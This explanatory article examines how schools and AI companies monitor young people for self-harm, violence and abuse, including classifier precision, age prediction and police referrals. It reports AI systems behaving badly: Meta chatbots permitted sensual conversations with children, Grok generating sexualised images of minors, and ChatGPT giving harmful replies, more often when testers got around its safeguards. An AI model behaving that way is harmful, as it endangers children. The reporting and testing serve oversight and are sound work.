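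Reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the Vancouver school district what kind of writing set off alerts, and officials accidentally sent them links to almost 3,500 unredacted documents that had no password. The writing of at least six pupils had potentially outed them to school officials. One had described transphobic slurs in an online survey whose unknown creator had falsely promised confidentiality. The files also included false alarms, such as an essay about consent, because Gaggle saved a screenshot for every alert. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It says that emergency contacts need links that work without a login before then, because they often receive alerts on their phones late at night.

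There is much less evidence about disability and race. O'Daffer and colleagues mention excessive discipline of pupils with disabilities and higher false positive rates for Black pupils as possible harms, but they studied company websites and could not measure either. A district could measure both by recording the outcome of each alert, as Lawrence did, along with the pupil's race and disability status.

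Gizmodo cites a study in which 6% of educators said immigration authorities had contacted them because of pupils' activity that monitoring software had picked up.

### Do the products prevent suicides?

Staff have good reason to believe the alerts help. A counsellor in Vancouver, who gets three or four a month, said that families often don't know about the problem until the district calls. A middle school pupil near Seattle who was possibly being trafficked in effect asked for help by writing messages on a school account, knowing that staff would read them.

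The companies' totals are much weaker evidence. GoGuardian (2025) claims that Beacon "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm". Its footnote shows that this is the number of pupils about whom Beacon alerted schools between March 2020 and July 2024. The claim is true only if every alert was right, each pupil would otherwise have come to harm, and the school's response prevented it.

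GoGuardian also points to Neosho, Missouri, which had an average of two pupil suicides a year before it adopted Beacon and none in the four years afterwards. If the true long-term rate had been two a year, the probability of four years without a suicide would be about 0.03%. But districts tend to buy such products after an unusually bad period, and if the long-term rate had been one every two years, the probability would be 14%. Neosho also began other mental health initiatives alongside Beacon.

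RAND, a research organisation, found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks in its 2023 review of the field, republished as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). It found no comprehensive study of how the programmes affect youth suicide. According to an essay in Time about the research, nobody had studied how many at-risk pupils the programmes failed to flag, or documented whether flagged pupils received care. RAND still considered the programmes potentially useful. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the report, warned that more alerts would not improve prevention in a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor.

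The one controlled comparison since then, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, compared youth suicide rates in 65 counties with sustained Beacon use and 1,236 other counties. The rates were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 they were 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. GoGuardian (2025) writes "We analyzed" in its summary of the findings, so the study does not seem to be independent of the company.

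The study makes only limited causal claims, with good reason. Counties were not randomly assigned to use Beacon, and those that kept using it may also have had more money or better mental health services. The effect is also surprisingly large. If Beacon covered half of the young people in those counties, it would have had to cut their suicide rate by about 53% to lower the county rate by 26.4%. A randomised trial could show whether Beacon reduces suicides, for example by staggering districts' start dates, but none seems to exist.

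Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, used Bark's data to compare 227 pupils who had set off a severe self-harm alert with 1,135 similar pupils who had not. Pupils with five or more types of earlier warning, such as alerts for cyberbullying, profanity or depression, had 79 times the odds of a severe alert compared with pupils with none. Even so, if one pupil in 10,000 without earlier warnings went on to a severe alert, fewer than 1% of those with five or more types would do so. The outcome was a severe alert confirmed by Bark's reviewers, not a suicide attempt recorded by a hospital. The study counted pupils as safe if they harmed themselves without writing about it on a school account.

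Monitoring may also discourage some pupils from looking for help. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even information about her period, after she learned about Gaggle. The software will miss a pupil in distress who does the same.

### Pupils' conversations with chatbots

School monitoring products now scan what pupils type into AI chatbots, separately from any alerts that chatbot companies send to parents. GoGuardian added this feature to Beacon in the summer of 2025, covering ChatGPT, Gemini and Talkie-AI among others, and Securly followed in November. Lightspeed Systems' *Governing AI in Schools* reports high-risk alerts from more than 130 AI-related sites, even in districts that block most generative AI. In DeLand, Florida, a 13-year-old used a school laptop to ask ChatGPT how to kill his friend in class. Gaggle alerted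 the campus police officer, who apprehended the boy. The boy said he had been joking (Euronews (2025)).

Securly's *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026) has the largest published figures, covering 1,454 districts from December 2025 to mid-April 2026. The last column is calculated from the company's counts.

| Chatbot | Conversations | Prompts flagged | Flags per 1,000 conversations |
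|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 838,344 | 35,934 | 43 |
| Gemini | 872,054 | 10,227 | 12 |
| Securly AI Chat | 436,975 | 848 | 2 |
| Other school AI tools | 105,103 | 420 | 4 |
| All | 2,252,476 | 47,429 | 21 |

These flags are for possible self-harm, violence or bullying. Securly describes them as about 2% of prompts, but 2% is the number of flagged prompts divided by the number of conversations. A conversation can contain many prompts, so the share of prompts flagged is probably lower. Securly also reports that 22% of conversations broke a district's rules, but nearly all of those were attempts to get the chatbot to do schoolwork.

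Securly has not published how many of the 47,429 flags were right, but the table allows a guess. Securly's own chatbot had only 2 flags per 1,000 conversations, so at most 2 per 1,000 were false alarms. If the false alarm rate were the same on ChatGPT, at least 41 of its 43 flags per 1,000 conversations would be right. The rate on ChatGPT is probably higher, though, because pupils may use the school's chatbot mostly for schoolwork and ChatGPT for stories, role-play and jokes, which are easier to mistake for danger.

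Klein (2026) reports in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* that Securly flagged about 2% of AI interactions but only 0.4% of web searches in the first 80 days of data. If the search flags caught every real case, and pupils were no more likely to write something worrying to a chatbot than to a search engine, at least four in five of the chatbot flags would be wrong. But pupils may well confide more in a chatbot, and a conversation gives them more room to do so. Securly's chief executive, Tammy Wincup, said that it was too early to explain the gap, and noted that the company had spent years refining its search alerts while its monitoring of AI was brand new.

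Some of the flags were clearly correct. One pupil asked a chatbot to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts, and another asked an AI tool about ways to die by suicide after a series of related searches. Securly identified both pupils to district officials. The first pupil was already trying to tell a parent, so the alert may mainly have brought help sooner, but the second might otherwise have told nobody.

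## Monitoring of conversations with AI chatbots

School software monitors pupils' chatbot conversations from outside, whereas the company that runs the chatbot holds every conversation in full. Its model also writes the replies, so the company can change the next one before anyone else knows there is a problem. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them each week, it would produce about ten million false alarms a week.

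### What the company can see and do

A chatbot company has the text of both sides of a conversation, often over months, and its users may be writing things they have told nobody else. By contrast, a hotline screener in Allegheny County sees a family's records, and Meta can see whom an adult contacts on WhatsApp but not what he writes. Checking live chatbot conversations is a form of interaction-layer monitoring, as opposed to scoring records about a person. The chatbot can also gather new evidence by asking questions. If a user writes that she can't go on, it can ask whether she is thinking about suicide, and her answer would add much more than a second classifier reading the same message.

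The company sees only the chat. A novelist, a worried friend, a teenager showing off and someone about to act can all type the same paragraph. The company also has to guess the writer's age.

A chatbot company can respond to a flagged conversation by changing the chatbot's reply, showing a helpline, restricting the account, alerting a parent or a contact the user has named, or telling the police. Showing a helpline by mistake does almost no harm, so the company can do it on weak evidence.

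Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a system can flag messages and change its replies without alerting a person who could visit the user.

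### Users at risk of suicide

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among a billion weekly users, that is 1.5 million people. A classifier that flagged 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would find 1.35 million people, miss 150,000 and raise almost 10 million false alarms. Its precision would be about 12%.

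That is good enough for showing a helpline, but not for anything that needs a human reviewer, because spending five minutes on each of the 11.3 million flags would take about 23,600 full-time reviewers. The chatbot could ask each flagged user directly. If 80% of the real cases and 5% of the others said they were thinking of suicide, precision among those who said yes would rise to 68%. But 270,000 people in danger would have denied it, so a denial is a poor reason to withdraw the helpline.

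The 0.15% is uncertain. OpenAI had to detect cases somehow to estimate it, and when a condition is this rare, even a small error rate distorts the estimate. If its method wrongly counted one in 1,000 harmless users and found 90% of the real cases, the true share would be about 0.06%, and the precision of the classifier in the example would be about 5%.

The companies have published more about their chatbots' replies than about the conversations they flag. In October 2025 OpenAI judged that its updated model replied as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. Anthropic runs a classifier on its chatbot Claude and shows users a helpline banner when the classifier detects a risk of suicide. It published similar tests in December 2025, in which Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear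 risk, but in 86% of longer test conversations. None of these percentages measures the precision or sensitivity of a classifier running on real users.

Outside testers have found more failures. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made. On three of the five most severe harms, it fell below the institute's 95% standard. (AI companies, including some whose products it tests, provide part of the institute's funding.)

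In November the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful, and 82% when its testers used simple ways around the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The two groups used different prompts and standards, so their percentages can't be compared with each other or with OpenAI's 91%. The percentages are evidence of missed cases, but they don't measure how often a real teenager gets a harmful reply, since the testers deliberately raised dangerous subjects. A test of false alarms could count how often ChatGPT offers a helpline to a pupil writing an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*.

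### Parental alerts

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. OpenAI's systems check conversations for signs of acute distress, and a small team reviews those that are flagged and alerts the parent if it sees a serious danger. If there is an imminent threat to life and OpenAI cannot reach a parent, it may contact the police. In August 2026 the company announced further alerts about eating disorders. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes alarm a parent unnecessarily, but considers that better than staying silent.

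Human review should raise the precision of these alerts well above 12%, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the share that were correct. The only figures come from testers and cover missed cases. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. If the system caught one in five such new accounts, the chance of no alert from 13 would be about 5%, so its sensitivity for new accounts is probably below 20%. ChatGPT also failed to notify parents in almost all of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests.

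The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. Waiting for repeated signs is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, and Roblox's Sentinel takes a similar approach to detecting grooming. But a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time may be in immediate danger. The system may also register test accounts as unusual, since a new user who mentions suicide immediately resembles a tester more than a typical teenager.

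An alert reaches a parent only if every earlier step works. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI treats 70% of teenagers in danger as teenagers, 20% of those have linked their account to a parent's, the classifier flags half of the linked accounts, and reviewers confirm 90% of those flags. About 6% of these teenagers' parents would be alerted, and a perfect classifier would raise that only to about 13%. Persuading more families to link their accounts could help more than a better classifier.

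A correct alert can also do harm. As with school alerts, it may reveal to a parent that the child is gay, or go to a parent who is hurting the child. OpenAI's reviewers can read the conversation first, but a teenager may not have mentioned how things are at home.

### Guessing how old a user is

Protections for teenagers depend on identifying which users are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced that ChatGPT would estimate this from the account's age, the hours when someone uses it, usage patterns, conversation topics and the age the user gave. The company's earlier *Building towards age prediction* (2025) puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. That priority favours a low threshold for classifying an account as under 18, which misses fewer teenagers but misclassifies more adults.

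Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 accounts registered to adults belong to teenagers, and that the model identifies 70% of them while misclassifying 2% of the adults as teenagers. It moves 35 teenagers and 19 adults into the teen version and misses 15 teenagers. Precision is 65%, far better than for suicide or violence, because under-age users are much more common. Across a billion such accounts, though, the model would still misclassify 19 million adults.

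TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in the teen version, some of whom thought that proving their age would invade their privacy. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account that the model reclassifies stays active, and its owner gets an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an identity-checking company. Adults who do so get the full version back. OpenAI tells people about the restriction, whereas Meta does not tell the adults it treats as suspicious about the limits it places on them. But adults who have done nothing wrong must still prove their age to correct OpenAI's mistake.

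Teenagers whom the model mistakes for adults are harder to find. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. ChatGPT moved none of them to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and it acknowledged this. The model might do better with real teenagers, since adult testers may keep adult hours and write like adults. The failure is still striking because stated age is one of the signals the model uses.

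A teenager's account can also be wrongly moved to the adult version when its owner's supposed eighteenth birthday passes. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager can verify the account's age, so a parent who thinks the change is an error cannot correct it. An adult in the teen version has far more reason to complain than a 15-year-old in the adult version, so complaints will make the system look too strict, however many teenagers it misses.

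Other companies depend on age checks too. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 and introduced its own age-estimation model alongside outside verification. Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it prepared a new version with parental controls. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude and looks for signs that a user is a minor. Google lets children under 13 use its chatbot Gemini through accounts that a parent manages, so the parent supplies the age. None of the four announced an error rate with these measures. With a ban like Character.AI's, a company does not have to judge what a teenager's conversation means, but the ban does not protect a teenager whom the age check mistakes for an adult.

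### Users who may harm a child

OpenAI announced new measures against child sexual exploitation on 16 November 2026. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* covers a tool for detecting abuse images, warnings within ChatGPT, guidance for developers and help for investigators.

When someone seems to be looking for child sexual abuse material, ChatGPT interrupts with a warning, explains the consequences and points the person towards help. OpenAI then deletes the flagged conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Repeated violations can bring longer suspensions, a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. A mild first response suits a flag that may be wrong, and someone close to offending may accept help more readily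 before there is a criminal case against them.

Such a system is likely to flag some abuse survivors by mistake. A woman describing how an uncle abused her when she was nine uses many of the same words as a man fantasizing about such abuse. A 24-hour suspension would cut her off in the middle of a disclosure and delete what she had written about the abuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on responding to such disclosures. OpenAI's announcement did not include the precision of the text warnings.

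Images are different, because OpenAI has published real error data for them. The company has long compared uploads with fingerprints of known abuse material, and its *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* adds that it used a classifier from Thorn to look for previously unknown abuse images. Its Child Safety Team reports all confirmed material to NCMEC. OpenAI sent NCMEC about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. ChatGPT had gained many users by then, so the increase is weak evidence of how accurate the reports were.

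OpenAI (2026) released its new classifier with a model card, which describes how a model was built and how well it works. The card is the first for any classifier of abuse images, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones.

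That comparison also implies that the existing tool's precision was at most about 52%. For every 100 images it flagged, the new classifier flags 52, and both sets contain about the same number of abusive images, so at least about 48 of the old tool's 100 flags were wrong. If the old precision was 10%, the new one is 19%, and if it was 40%, the new one is 77%. The old tool may well have been Thorn's classifier. If so, its precision on ordinary uploads was far below the 99% that the European Commission cites, although OpenAI may also have chosen a lower threshold.

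Three companies that tested the new classifier early reported results of their own, which Newsroom America summarised.

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse images | Precision, but only for the highest scores |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | A rough guide to precision, since a confirmed case need not bring a ban |
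| SafetyKit | The classifier found 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children | Sensitivity, for drawn material only |

The first two companies offer tools for generating images or video, where attempts to make abusive material may be more common than among ordinary uploads, so precision is likely to be lower on a messaging service.

The classifier detects abuse images of some groups of children less reliably than others. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that it flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. At those rates, it would miss 387 of every thousand such images of Black children and 97 to 155 of every thousand from each of the other groups. It also does worse on the youngest children,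 according to ROOST. Reporting only one overall sensitivity would hide both gaps.

Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to find the cause, and they caution that American racial categories describe people's appearance poorly. They also defend the company for publishing the figures, because no other developer of such classifiers has released a model card and nobody can tell whether rival classifiers are better or worse. Companies that expect criticism or lawsuits for disclosing a gap have a reason not to measure it.

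### Planned violence and the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said that when a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, its systems send the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, they may refer the case to the police. At the time, OpenAI did not refer users who threatened only themselves, citing those users' privacy.

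Violence is much harder to detect than suicide because it is much rarer. The table shows the same classifier applied to a billion weekly users, assuming that one in a million is planning an attack.

| | Suicidal planning | Planned violence |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 1,500,000 | 1,000 |
| Found | 1,350,000 | 900 |
| Missed | 150,000 | 100 |
| False alarms | 9,985,000 | 9,999,990 |
| Precision | 12% | 0.009% |

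About one violence flag in 11,000 is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 1.1 million. No company could pass flags like these straight to the police, so the system depends almost entirely on reviewers, who have to find the 900 correct flags among ten million without knowing what any of these people do offline.

Monitoring can fail even when the software works. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Staff had discussed telling the Canadian police, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, but the company decided that the conversations did not show credible or imminent planning. It contacted the police only after the attack.

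Canada's minister for artificial intelligence summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. The company then loosened its criteria for referring users to the police, so that reviewers can refer someone who has not named all three of a target, a method and a time. It also set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and promised to look harder for banned users who return, after discovering that the attacker had opened a second account. OpenAI said it would have referred the first account under the new rules.

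The change will catch some cases that the old rules missed, but the number of false positives it adds depends on how many accounts OpenAI bans for similar writing, which the company has not disclosed. Suppose it bans 2,000 a year and two belong to future attackers. If reviewers refer the 100 most specific cases and find one attacker, 1% of referrals are correct. If they refer all 2,000, they find both attackers, but finding the second takes 1,900 more referrals and only 0.1% of all referrals are correct.

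Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do with a referral. Checking their own files places little burden on an innocent person and adds information the company lacks. In Tumbler Ridge, officers had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns from it, so a report about violent writing would have meant more to them than it did to OpenAI. Armed visits to all 2,000 homes would be dangerous, and some of the people visited would only have been writing fiction.

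### When the chatbot sexualises a minor

A chatbot can itself cause harm. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. Newsroom America reported that Virginia and Oregon sued in 2026 over sexualised images of children that xAI's chatbot Grok had created.

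Base rates matter much less when a company filters its own chatbot's replies, because it can correct the system without accusing anyone. If a filter checks each reply before a teenager sees it and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, the teenager sometimes gets a bland answer or has to ask again. This does little harm, so the company can set the threshold for blocking very low.

Developers can also measure sensitivity, which is nearly impossible for grooming between people. They can send the chatbot thousands of test prompts and count the bad replies, without waiting for a victim to come forward. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens this way and found that it kept refusing explicit sexual role-play. OpenAI's rules for under-18s also forbid first-person sexual role-play that is not explicit. ChatGPT still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it like a person, although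 the rules prohibit it from encouraging emotional dependence.

Protections that depend on the user's age, such as a ban on sexual role-play with minors, fail when the company mistakes a child for an adult. Rules that apply to everyone, such as a ban on sexualised images of minors, are therefore safer. Refusing a request may not be enough, however, since an adult who asks for a sexualised picture of a child may be a danger to children.

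### The laws and the dispute over new duties

American federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know of it, but does not require them to search for it. But since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar protocol and adds protections for minors, such as reminders to take a break.

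Many more bills are pending. By August 2026 state legislators had introduced nearly 100 about chatbots, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. In Congress, Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz proposed the CHATBOT Act in April, which would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. OpenAI supports another proposal, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which ConnectSafely's *AI for youth shouldn't just be powerful, it must be safe* describes as a risk-based framework. OpenAI's own *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to update their exploitation laws to cover AI while encouraging safety work by responsible providers.

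Child safety groups doubt that companies will do enough without legal pressure. The Center for Countering Digital Hate argues that the stakes are too high for a safeguard to fail "even once". Its research is supporting Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, which accuses the company of endangering children and misleading parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them.

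A detection system can be sure of never missing a case only if it flags everyone. A law that punishes companies for each missed case and never for a false alarm would push them towards doing so. In the suicide example, flagging everyone would do little damage if companies had to show a helpline, as the laws in New York and California require, but a great deal if they had to call the police. Legislators who want a duty to report threats of violence would have to say how strong the evidence must be, which OpenAI's reviewers misjudged in 2025.

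Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions and bans on chatbots for minors, because they would inconvenience adults and cut children off from useful tools. But she does want policymakers to address children's conversations about suicide. Her main alternatives are better parental controls and a "child flag", which a parent would switch on once per device and which apps and websites would have to check. The flag would avoid misclassifying adults as children, and nobody would have to upload an identity document. But it would miss teenagers whose parents never switched it on, and they may be the ones who most need help.

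The reliance on parents is the weakest part of her case. *Digital safety charity criticises EU over AI Act's 'get-out clauses'* (Brennan, 2026) reports that Olwyn Beresford, lead researcher at the Irish charity CyberSafeKids, believes experience has already shown that parental controls are not a solution. The failed test alerts on ChatGPT support Beresford's view, since a parent who trusts an alert that never comes may be worse off than one who expects none. However, strict age checks would not have fixed those alerts, because the test accounts were already linked to a parent.

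Neither side has much data on false alarms, and current laws will produce little. From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service, but not how many of those referrals were warranted. The number of referrals will rise if more users are in danger, if the software gets better at detecting danger, or if it starts flagging harmless text such as song lyrics.
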